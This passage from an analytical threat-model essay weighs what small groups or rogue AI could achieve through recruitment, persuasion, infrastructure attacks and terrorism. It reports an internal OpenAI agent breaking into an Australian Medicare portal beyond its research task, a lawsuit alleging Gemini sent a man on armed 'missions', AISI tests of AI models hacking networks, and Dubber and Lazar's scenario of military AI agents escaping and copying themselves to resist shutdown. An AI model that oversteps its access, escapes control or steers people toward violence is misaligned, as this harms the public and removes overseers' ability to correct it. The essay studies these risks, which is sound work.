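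A marketplace also has a record of every offer, much as an AI company can record what its customers ask for. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 51 abusive offers and one harmless one. They tested the rules on offers they had already studied, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. Still, the site apparently had no such screening at the time. Payments go through ordinary cards and bank transfers, so banks could also notice the abuse.

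It is less clear whom the police would hold responsible. A worker might not know what a task is for, and the AI agent is not a legal person. The JURIST commentary points out that criminal liability usually depends on what someone intended or knew, but an agent may give an instruction that its owner never saw and could not have predicted. This uncertainty might slow an investigation, but it would not stop a company from closing an account.

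### The complaint against Google

A lawsuit filed in March 2026 describes a very different way an AI system might direct someone. Joel Gavalas alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini sent his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida, on a series of missions. According to the complaint, Jonathan came to believe that Gemini was his conscious "AI wife", trapped near Miami International Airport. He allegedly went there armed in September 2025 to intercept a truck and stage a "catastrophic accident" (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old*). The truck never appeared and he attacked no one. He killed himself a few days later.

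Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. Google has asked the court to dismiss the case. The judge had not ruled when Beck described the motion in *The Rabbit Hole*, so the family's account is an allegation that no court has tested.

If the reported allegations are accurate, a chatbot persuaded a man to prepare for violence without paying him. He would be closer to Weinstein's committed recruit than to a disposable agent, except that his cause was a delusion. The allegations don't show that Gemini had a goal the missions would have served. It allegedly sent him to meet a truck that did not come, so even complete obedience achieved nothing for anyone.

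Even if such cases were as rare as one in ten million users, a rate invented for illustration, a chatbot with 500 million users would affect 50 people. But an adversary would have little control over who they were, where they lived or what they could do. People in a severe crisis are also unlikely to be reliable, and their families may notice that something is wrong. The danger to them and to anyone nearby is serious, but they would be of little use in a campaign against a state.

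### Changed opinions and costly actions

Experiments give a better idea of how AI systems affect ordinary people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Talking with the models changed people's political opinions, and more than a third of the effect remained a month later. The most persuasive models also tended to be less accurate.

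Changing a vote is harder. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to AI models before the 2024 American presidential election. A model that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. The effects were larger, around 10 points, in experiments before elections in Canada and Poland.

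All these results come from survey answers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), also by Hackenburg and colleagues, measured whether people signed real petitions or gave money to charity. AI persuasion raised petition signing by nearly 20 percentage points, but its effects on opinions did not predict its effects on actions. An AI model that is better at changing minds may therefore be no better at getting people to act, and ranking AI models by opinion change could be misleading in a threat model.

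Signing a petition takes a few seconds and carries almost no risk. No ethical experiment can test whether an AI could persuade someone to risk prison, so there is no data on the high-risk actions that matter most. The participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot and were paid for their time. An adversary would first have to get people's attention, and anyone asked to commit a crime could report the request.

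People might take serious risks for an AI, even though we lack data showing that they would. Russia's recruits took such risks for a few hundred euros. Paying people is probably the easier way for an AI with money to recruit them, though pay also attracts opportunists.

### What hired hands cannot replace

Mass movements, in which hundreds of thousands of people take part because they want to, are at the opposite extreme from the disposable agent. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, end an occupation or secede. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent.

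Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, roughly 150,000 more than the average violent one. Joining a strike or a march is easier than joining an armed group, so a peaceful movement can include older people, parents and civil servants. Some of them have relatives in the police or army, and soldiers are less willing to shoot at a crowd that might contain their families. Participants can also stop working, paying or obeying, which threatens any government that depends on them.

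As with armed groups, people join movements partly because the movements are already succeeding, and the data leave out those that never grew large enough to count as campaigns.

Chenoweth later pointed out that almost no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. This is not a firm rule, as there are at least two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. In Poland, 3.5 per cent would be about 1.3 million people, whereas ICCT has identified 172 perpetrators in all of Europe.

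Money alone would not close that gap. At RentAHuman's median price of $25 per worker, hiring 1.3 million people for a single task would cost about $33 million, which a state or a rich criminal group could afford. Those people might fill the streets for an afternoon, but few would risk their jobs in a long strike or stay when the police moved in. Just a few of them could also reveal who was paying. The government could then dismiss the whole crowd as hired, including anyone who had come sincerely.

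Even real mass movements have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from about 65 per cent in the 1990s to less than 34 per cent after 2010. Armed campaigns succeeded even less often, at about 8 per cent. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns fell from 2.7 to 1.3 per cent of the population over the same period. Governments had also learned to respond more cleverly, for instance by dividing movements or provoking them into violence.

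Chenoweth also blames a reliance on street demonstrations and online organising, which can produce a large crowd before there is an organisation that can keep it together. An AI system that could call people onto the streets within days would mainly help movements with what they already find easiest.

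## Attacks on critical infrastructure

A few people may be able to stop trains or cut off heating across part of a city, even though they can't stage a general strike. Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, transport, health and communications whose failure disrupts a society. Attacking it gives a small adversary leverage because many people depend on few facilities and one failure can cause others. RTÉ (2026) reported that an arson attack that cut off power to part of Berlin in January 2026 also disrupted trains, cut internet access and at first affected the power supply to some hospitals.

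### Why most failures end quickly

Storms, old equipment and mistakes often cause infrastructure to fail, so operators have a lot of practice at restoring it. Engineers normally design a power grid with enough spare capacity to keep supplying customers if any one large component fails. If that is not enough, staff can often run equipment by hand while crews repair or bypass the damage, and neighbouring operators can lend people and parts.

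The length of a power cut depends more on the damage to equipment than on the number of people affected. In April 2025 a technical failure cut power to almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, over 50 million people, but nearly everyone had power again by the next morning. The Berlin attack cut power to about 100,000 people, but the outage lasted four days because fire had destroyed equipment that crews had to replace.

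Five attacks show how much the results can vary.

| Attack | Attacker | Scale | Recovery | Cost | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Russian state | 225,000 customers lost power | Up to 6 hours | Unclear | US criminal charges |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian state | Organisations in over 60 countries | Days to months | About $10 billion | Sanctions and US criminal charges |
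| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Criminals | Supplier of 45% of US East Coast fuel | 5 days to restart | $4.4 million ransom, plus disruption | New security rules |
| Poland's energy sector, 2025 | Probably Russian state | Over 30 wind and solar farms, 2 heat plants | Customers kept power and heat | Unclear | New security advice |
| Berlin, 2026 | Far-left group | 45,000 households, 2,200 businesses | About 100 hours | Unclear | Criticism of the mayor, pressure for a stricter law |

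### What small groups have done

The Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), a far-left organisation, claimed responsibility for the Berlin attack. *Consequences of the Berlin blackout* (Frymark, 2026) describes it as a set of independent cells active since 2011. The police had arrested no one for this attack or the group's earlier ones. The group is a good example of a loose network that survives in a capable state.

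The power cut was the city's longest since 1945 and affected 74 care homes. The grid operator, Stromnetz Berlin, reconnected about 7,000 households by early the next morning (Bernama, *Power Restored to 7,000 Berlin Homes After Suspected Arson Attack*, 2026), but about 24,700 were still waiting on the fourth day (DW, 2026). It restored the rest using temporary connections. The operator later thanked the army, relief agencies, other infrastructure companies and many other grid operators for their help (Stromnetz Berlin, *Electricity is now restored for everyone*, 2026).

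The group said it had meant to hit the fossil fuel industry, not to cause power cuts. It won no concession on fossil fuels. The mayor, Kai Wegner, drew heavy criticism for playing tennis on the day of the attack and making false claims about his part in the relief effort. Frymark expected the attack to lead to a stricter law on protecting infrastructure, which would make the group's next attack harder.

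An attack in Moore County, North Carolina, in December 2022 had a very similar effect. About 45,000 customers lost power, and it took four days to restore it to all of them. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and both are well known because they were unusually successful. But they show that a few people without state backing can impose several days of hardship on a town or district.

The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 affected a much larger area. The company's pipeline carries about 45 per cent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. After criminals attacked the company's computers for ransom, it shut the pipeline as a precaution. The pipeline restarted after five days, but by then thousands of filling stations had run dry, partly because of panic buying. The chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that he had authorised a payment of $4.4 million. The US Justice Department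 later recovered about half the payment's value.

The criminals had not stopped the fuel themselves, and they said afterwards that they wanted money and had no political aims. A small group can therefore cause national disruption if the victim's safety measures amplify the attack. Such an effect is hard for an attacker to predict or repeat because it depends on how the company and its regulators respond, which they can change.

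### What states have done

The 2015 attack on Ukraine was the first publicly confirmed case in which hackers caused a power cut. The attack hit three regional electricity companies and affected about 225,000 customers, according to a US government alert two months later. Staff restored power within hours by operating equipment manually, but the companies worked without some of their automation for much longer. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this attack, NotPetya and several others.

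The two power cuts can be roughly compared in customer-hours without electricity. The Ukrainian one caused at most 1.35 million (225,000 customers × 6 hours). Berlin's caused at least 2 million, counting only the households known to be without power at each stage. By this measure, a few arsonists caused a larger outage than a state's best hackers. The comparison is a little unfair to the hackers, whose attack may have been partly a demonstration, but it fits the general rule that physical damage takes longer to repair than damage done by hacking.

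NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017, was far more expensive. A former White House official confirmed to the magazine Wired an estimate of $10 billion in damage. The shipping company Maersk took ten days to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. Its chairman later said that the company handled about 80 per cent of its usual volume during that time, largely by hand. NotPetya is the strongest evidence that software can do great harm in many places at once, but most of the harm was lost business, and no country lost its power or water.

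The December 2025 attack on Poland was more clearly an attempt to deprive people of something they needed. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), from the national computer emergency response team, compares the attack to arson. It took place just before New Year, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The targets included more than 30 wind and solar farms and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept producing electricity. Security software at the heat plant blocked the attack, and no customer lost heating.

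More than seven months after the attack, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that the attackers had also hit a second heat plant, which served 50,000 residents. There they did shut down a turbine, but the operators responded quickly and again nobody lost heating. The investigation took over three months. Poland was therefore partly lucky and partly well prepared, though it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

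The attack also shows how hard attribution can be, even for experts with access to the evidence. CERT Polska blamed a group that *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* (Paganini, 2026) links to Russia's FSB security service. The companies ESET and Dragos instead blamed Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence, according to the encyclopedia article *2025 cyberattack on Polish power grid*. Both groups point to the Russian state, so the disagreement had little practical importance, but it would matter much more if one suspect were a criminal group or a rogue AI.

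### Ukraine's grid under missile attack

Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy system with missiles and drones since October 2022, on a scale that no small group could approach. On 23 November 2022 an attack left most of the country's consumers without power and disconnected its working nuclear plants from the grid. All the plants were reconnecting within two days. The International Energy Agency reported in 2024 that about half of Ukraine's generating capacity was occupied, damaged or destroyed in the first winter of these attacks. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated the direct damage to the energy sector at more than $16 billion by May 2024.

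Ukrainians have endured long daily power cuts and cold homes, and some have died as a result. But the attacks have not made Ukraine surrender. Its engineers have repaired the same facilities many times, often with equipment from other European countries, which also sell Ukraine electricity.

For a threat model, this is close to an upper limit on what attacks on the power supply alone can achieve politically. An adversary that expects blackouts to make a government give in would need a reason to think its target is less determined than Ukraine. Ukrainians are fighting for national survival, and by Mack's reasoning a government with less at stake might give up sooner. Ukraine has also had foreign help, which an isolated country would lack.

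Russia showed in 2015 that it could cut off power in Ukraine by hacking, but since 2022 it has attacked the grid mainly with missiles and drones, most likely because they do more lasting damage. Better Ukrainian cyber defences may also have contributed, and a state already at war has less reason to prefer a weapon it can deny using.

### How common attacks are

Famous cases are a biased sample, because an attack that achieves nothing rarely becomes famous. The Energy Infrastructure Attack Database, which Jennifer Giroux, Peter Burgherr and Laura Melkunaite described in a 2013 article, is meant to include lesser-known attacks too. It covers attacks by non-state groups worldwide since 1980, and lists nearly 400 a year in the decade before the article, up from well under 200 a year before 1999. Many were part of an insurgency, and others were thefts or kidnappings for ransom. If attacks on this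 scale regularly brought down governments, there would be many more examples of governments falling this way.

The typical effect of attacks on critical infrastructure seems to be small. In the United States, the body that oversees grid reliability received about 2,800 reports of gunfire, vandalism and other physical incidents in 2023. Reuters reported that about 3 per cent of them caused power cuts or other problems with operations. That figure can't be used as the success rate of a determined attacker, because many of the incidents were thefts or random vandalism that weren't intended to cause a power cut.

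Insurgents have sometimes damaged infrastructure faster than crews could repair it. In 2001 Colombian guerrillas bombed the Caño Limón oil pipeline about 170 times, putting it out of action for most of the year. According to the US Government Accountability Office, this cost the Colombian government around $500 million in revenue. The army then moved more troops into the area with American help, and by 2004 attacks had fallen to 17.

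The pipeline ran through remote country where the guerrillas were stronger than the police, so they could attack it repeatedly without being caught. This would be much harder for an adversary in a capable state, because each attack gives investigators more evidence. The Vulkangruppe has avoided arrest, but Frymark attributes only three serious attacks to it between March 2024 and January 2026, each in a different place.

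The faster the repairs, the more often an attacker must succeed to leave a district without power for a given share of the time. If the district has *T* days of normal service between attacks and each repair takes *R* days, it is without power for *R*/(*T* + *R*) of the time. If repairs took about four days, as in Berlin, one attack a year would leave the district without power 1 per cent of the time. To reach 10 per cent, the attacker would have to succeed again after every 36 days of normal service. If repairs took six hours, as in Ukraine in 2015, that interval would fall to little more than two days.

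To sustain disruption, an attacker must therefore either cause damage that takes very long to repair or succeed repeatedly against defenders who learn from each attack. Small groups have rarely managed either. The main question about AI is whether it could make either one feasible.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

AI systems can now break into small, weakly defended computer networks without help, at least in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. AISI reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of them, which simulates a company network of this kind. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

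The institute then built a much harder range, named Zero Energy. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it had stronger security and no planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to build and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin also gives the results for three OpenAI models.

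| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

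Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) identifies three conditions that made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The lack of safeguards matters least if the attacker is a rogue AI, which might have none, or someone who has stolen a model. The absence of defenders matters a great deal for any attacker. In Poland, defences stopped the attack on the larger heat plant, and staff limited the effects at the smaller one. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also argues that tests should include active defenders.

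Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence about this one network. If the true success rate were below 78 per cent, this result would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. But all the runs were on the same range, so they are much weaker evidence of how the models would do elsewhere.

The cost may be the most important number. A model that can do this work for $168 greatly reduces the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer thinks has held back cyberattacks. At that price, an attacker could afford to fail many times. However, entering a company's network is only an early step towards turning off its customers' power. The attackers in Poland reached the systems of dozens of energy facilities, but no customer lost electricity or heat.

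Another AISI range, Cooling Tower, provides a little evidence about later steps. It simulates an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs physical equipment. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. No model had solved it before. But a simulation has no engineers who can run a machine by hand, so even a perfect score would leave the effect on real customers uncertain.

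### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government system. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

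The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

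The delay was more worrying.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of it | 92 |

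OpenAI found the breach only by reviewing billions of past agent runs. Albanese complained that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026). The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the incident strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

The breach is useful evidence about detection, although it was not an attack on a service and the agent apparently had no hostile aim. Nobody in the Australian government noticed the agent for almost three months, whereas everyone in south-west Berlin knew at once that something had gone wrong. An intruder that breaks nothing can stay hidden for a long time, but hiding becomes much harder once it interrupts a service.

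So far, attackers seem to be using AI to do familiar things faster. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the NCSC reported in November 2026 a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which exploited a new kind of weakness. The agency expects this to change, and its *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years.

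### Dubber and Lazar's argument for catastrophe

Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar, of the Australian National University, think the danger could be much greater than in any of the historical cases. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), they argue that AI agents that plan and carry out military cyber operations without human direction could cause a catastrophe even if they were not superintelligent.

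According to this argument, a state's military AI agent would probably be designed to attack infrastructure, because threatening an enemy's power, fuel and water is a way to coerce it. A smaller country might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if its government were destroyed, as a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons. Fear of falling behind would push states to deploy these agents before testing them properly, and one might escape or exceed its orders.

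Dubber and Lazar then compare a rogue agent with a rogue military robot. The robot can do only limited damage before it runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas software needs neither and can copy itself. Once copies were running on machines in many countries, shutting down one copy would achieve little, and defenders could never be certain that they had found them all. The agent could keep attacking infrastructure for as long as any copy survived.

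They dispute the objection that autonomous systems are too fragile, arguing that the digital world is easier for software to interpret than a battlefield, and that NotPetya and a similar program, WannaCry, did more than $14 billion of damage without being able to adapt. They also dispute the objection that defenders would notice such large programs being copied, since companies have failed to notice very large thefts of data. They doubt that an international ban would work, because cyber weapons are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect.

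Dubber and Lazar conceded in 2025 that no such agent was known to exist. They said the weakest link was an AI system's ability to pursue a mission reliably by itself in messy conditions. The AISI test has since weakened that reservation considerably. Dubber and Lazar also admit that running one model across many scattered machines would be slow and difficult. That problem remains, and it is a form of the computing shortage that would limit any rogue AI.

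The argument is a better explanation of why an agent would be hard to eliminate than of why it would cause a catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar take their definition of catastrophe from the legal scholar Richard Posner, who placed the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. No peacetime attack on infrastructure has killed nearly that many. To do so, an agent would probably have to deprive millions of people of water, heat or medical care for weeks, while everyone responsible for those services tried to restore them.

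Past recoveries suggest that this would be very difficult. Hackers cut off power to Ukrainian customers for hours, and Maersk kept most of its trade moving by hand after a cyberattack. An agent that survived could attack again, but survival alone would make it only a persistent nuisance, because operators could disconnect the affected systems and run them manually, leaving it nothing to hack.

However, past attacks are weaker evidence about an attack on many places at once. Berlin's grid operator could borrow people from other operators because their own networks were working. Suppose a country has enough crews to repair ten districts at a time, at four days each. If 50 districts need repairs, the last will wait 20 days instead of four. Ukraine has faced something like this and has coped, but with spare parts from countries that were not under attack, and a global attack could leave no country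 able to send them.

Manual operation also works only where the equipment allows it and enough staff know how to do it. Dubber and Lazar recommend manual controls, paper or other non-digital backups, and networks divided so that a failure in one part does not spread. They warn that existing infrastructure often lacks these, usually because of cost. The recoveries in Ukraine and at Maersk support this advice, but they weaken the prediction of catastrophe only for operators who could recover in the same way.

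Several days without power is a reasonable estimate of a bad outcome from a single attack on one region of a capable state. AI does not obviously change this estimate, because the time needed to replace burnt equipment does not depend on who planned the fire. There is no good historical base rate for simultaneous cyberattacks on many countries. The closest case is NotPetya, which could not select its targets or adapt its methods.

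## How much harm a small group can do, and what AI tools add

The saboteurs in Berlin left thousands of people cold for days but did not set out to kill anyone. Groups that do want to kill have occasionally killed thousands of people for surprisingly little money.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. They cost al-Qaida between $400,000 and $500,000, according to *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a study by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, staff of the US commission that investigated the attacks. Al-Qaida was raising about $30 million a year at the time, so the plot used less than 2 per cent of one year's income. The hijackers sent back about $26,000 in the last few days before the attacks.

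That figure covers only the plot itself. Al-Qaida also paid for training camps and gave the Taliban about $20 million a year, which helped it keep its sanctuary in Afghanistan. A group with half a million dollars but no camps or sanctuary probably could not have carried out the same plot.

### What plots cost

Most terrorist plots are far cheaper. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) estimated the costs of 40 jihadist cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013.

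| Estimated cost | Cells |
|---|---|
| Nothing spent before the police stopped the plot | 3 |
| Under $100 | 3 |
| $100 to $1,000 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 20 |
| $10,000 to $20,000 | 5 |
| Over $20,000 | 3 |
| Not possible to estimate | 2 |

Three quarters of the cells spent less than $10,000. The estimates are a little low because, for foiled plots, they include only what the cell had already spent. They also cover only the 40 best-documented cells of the 110 known from those years.

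About half of the cells paid for everything themselves, mostly from wages and savings, and only a quarter had money from an international terrorist organisation. The self-financed cells were more likely to carry out their attacks (53 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of those with outside support). This fits Shapiro's argument that every contact adds to the risk of exposure. However, self-financed cells also tended to be smaller and to plan cheaper attacks, which may be easier to complete.

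Money still mattered to some cells. In almost a third of the cases, Oftedal found references to the cell or its members being short of money. Several members of one network could not afford to travel to Afghanistan for training. The cells also relied on propaganda and camps that larger organisations had paid for. None of the cheapest attacks killed many people, while the three most expensive plots included the 2004 Madrid train bombings, which killed about 190.

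A small group's shortage of money is therefore a poor reason to rule out a single deadly attack. It gives more reason to doubt that the group could keep up a long campaign, since the cells Oftedal studied paid no salaries and rarely planned more than one attack.

### The heavy tail

A few attacks account for a large share of the deaths from terrorism. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, examined 9,101 attacks since 1968 that killed at least one person. These attacks killed about four people on average, and the deadliest, in New York on 9/11, killed 2,749.

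Clauset and colleagues found that deaths in the larger attacks follow a power law, a pattern in which very large values are rare but never negligible. Such a wide range would be impossible if deaths varied the way people's heights do. The researchers calculate that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record.

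In a power law, the probability that an attack kills exactly *x* people is proportional to *x*^(−*a*), where *a* is a number estimated from the data. Adding up the probabilities for *x* and everything above it gives the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people:

P(X ≥ x) ∝ x^(−(a−1))

Clauset and colleagues estimated *a* at 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06, for attacks that killed at least 12 people. If we round this to 2.4, attacks become about 25 (10^1.4) times rarer when the minimum death toll is ten times higher, so we should expect about one attack that kills at least 200 people for every 25 that kill at least 20. Moving *a* up or down by one standard error changes this ratio to 28 or 21.

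The same formula implies that the deadliest tenth of these attacks cause about half of the deaths, so the typical attack is a poor guide to the danger. Clauset and colleagues took a standard statistical model of which countries suffer terrorism and adapted it to predict deaths per attack. It predicted fewer than ten deaths for each attack in the data.

Rich countries had fewer attacks, but severe attacks made up a larger share of them. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy states, had 11 per cent of the attacks that killed or injured anyone. Counting deaths and injuries together, *a* was about 2.0 in those countries and 2.5 elsewhere, so an attack with ten times the casualties was about 10 times rarer in the OECD and 32 times rarer outside it. A capable state may be better at preventing ordinary attacks than the worst ones. But the database mostly left out domestic attacks before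 1998, and Clauset and colleagues think this made large attacks look more common than they were.

### Another attack the size of 9/11

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used this pattern to estimate the chance of at least one attack as large as 9/11 between 1968 and 2007. They used data on 13,274 deadly attacks from that period, leaving out 9/11 itself.

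The answer depends on how quickly attacks larger than any in the data become less likely as their size increases, so they tried two alternatives to the power law. Both make enormous attacks rarer, and the data did not settle which of the three was right. They also forecast the chance of such an attack between 2012 and 2021, under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks a year.

| Model of the tail | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
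|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

The power-law figure for 1968–2007 rises to 35 per cent if the start of the tail is also estimated from the data. Under the power law in the table, each deadly attack had about a 1 in 37,000 chance of being as large as 9/11, which gives a 30 per cent chance of at least one that large across 13,000 attacks. On any of these estimates, 9/11 was unlikely, but not extremely unlikely.

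No attack of that size occurred between 2012 and 2021. This barely tests the forecasts, because the models gave that result a 54 to 81 per cent chance, assuming 2,000 attacks a year. But terrorism was much more frequent in the mid-2010s than in 2007, which counts slightly against the higher forecasts. The deadliest attacks since 2001 include the Islamic State's massacre of more than 1,500 cadets in Iraq in 2014 and the Hamas-led attack on Israel in October 2023, which killed about 1,200 people. Both groups held territory and had thousands of fighters, so neither attack is a good example of what a small cell can do.

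The method treats attacks as independent draws from a process that does not change. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, which introduces a discussion of the paper, reports that other statisticians questioned the independence assumption and the modelling of rare events. Clauset and Woodard accept that the process will probably change in the long run. They also point out that their data contain only attacks that took place, so the estimates assume that governments will prevent attacks about as well as they did before.

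Extrapolating far beyond 9/11 is even less safe. With *a* at 2.4, an attack 100 times as deadly as 9/11 would be about 630 times rarer. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, that means one every 12,000 years or slightly less, on average. But almost all the data come from guns and bombs, so we can't tell from them how often someone would kill hundreds of thousands of people by other means, or whether a new technology would make that easier.

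### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo made the best-known attempt to kill on that scale and failed, despite having advantages that most terrorists lack. It was a Japanese religious movement whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and estimates of its wealth run from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. Its members included many scientists and engineers, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

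Aum also operated freely for years. Japan recognised it as a religious organisation in 1989, and the police were slow to investigate it. That same year, its members murdered a lawyer who had opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son, and the police did not solve the case until 1995.

Aum worked on biological and chemical weapons for about five years. Its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Its two main chemical attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 22 people, including two who died of their injuries many years later, and thousands more needed treatment. The Madrid bombers killed more than eight times as many people with a tiny fraction of the money.

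*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a Center for a New American Security report by Richard Danzig and colleagues, draws on interviews with former senior members of the group, some of them in prison. The report attributes Aum's failures partly to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by doing a task and can't easily get from written instructions. Aum's scientists had degrees but little experience of this kind of work, and secrecy kept the group from bringing in outsiders who had it.

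The group's structure made things worse. Asahara could start and fund a project immediately, but a hierarchy built on devotion was bad at judging whether the project was working. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues more generally that such programmes depend on people sharing what they learn. A group that separates its members for security also stops them learning from each other. This is a version of Shapiro's dilemma in which secrecy reduces the group's skill as well as control.

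Danzig and colleagues do not find the case very reassuring. Aum kept trying after its failures, and its chemical work improved. It rushed the subway attack because it had learned that the police were about to raid its buildings, and with more time it might have killed more people. Aum is also a single case, and another group with the same resources might have a more sensible leader.

Attacks with less exotic weapons are further evidence that practical skill matters. In 2007 a British cell that included a doctor and an engineer tried to set off two car bombs in London and then attacked Glasgow airport. None of the bombs exploded, and only one person, an attacker, died. In Mosul, the Islamic State became good at building vehicle bombs through long trial and error, but their quality fell in 2017 as its skilled engineers died, according to *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, a 2026 Hudson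 Institute paper by Broekaert and Clarke. Written instructions evidently did not make up for the loss of those engineers.

### Does AI replace practical skill?

AI systems are very good at supplying knowledge that people can write down. They can also answer questions when something goes wrong, which a manual can't. A group like Aum might use one in place of the outside experts it was afraid to hire. The group would still have to do the physical work, and an AI adviser would not help much if the leader ignored bad news or if its answers were too agreeable.

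Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is the Norwegian extremist who killed 77 people in July 2011. He had taught himself to make a large bomb, which many people would have expected to require training.

The example shows that one determined person can acquire some practical skills alone, but not how often people succeed, because those who try and fail attract much less attention. The bomb killed eight of the 77 victims, and the rest died in a shooting. Making a bomb is also probably a poor guide to the harder work that Aum failed at. Still, no one has a good measurement of how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is, and if it is weaker than most assessments assume, the risk from AI is higher than they suggest. Since 2025, Anthropic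 and OpenAI have both released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would give novices significant help with biological weapons.

Motive also limits how much harm groups do. CSIS argues that even very violent groups usually have supporters they don't want to kill, and that most have shown little interest in mass-casualty biological attacks. Aum had no such constituency, and neither do the people the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists, who want society to collapse. Such extremists have often lacked the organisation to do much harm, so an AI system that did some of an organisation's work would help them more than it would help a group that was already organised.

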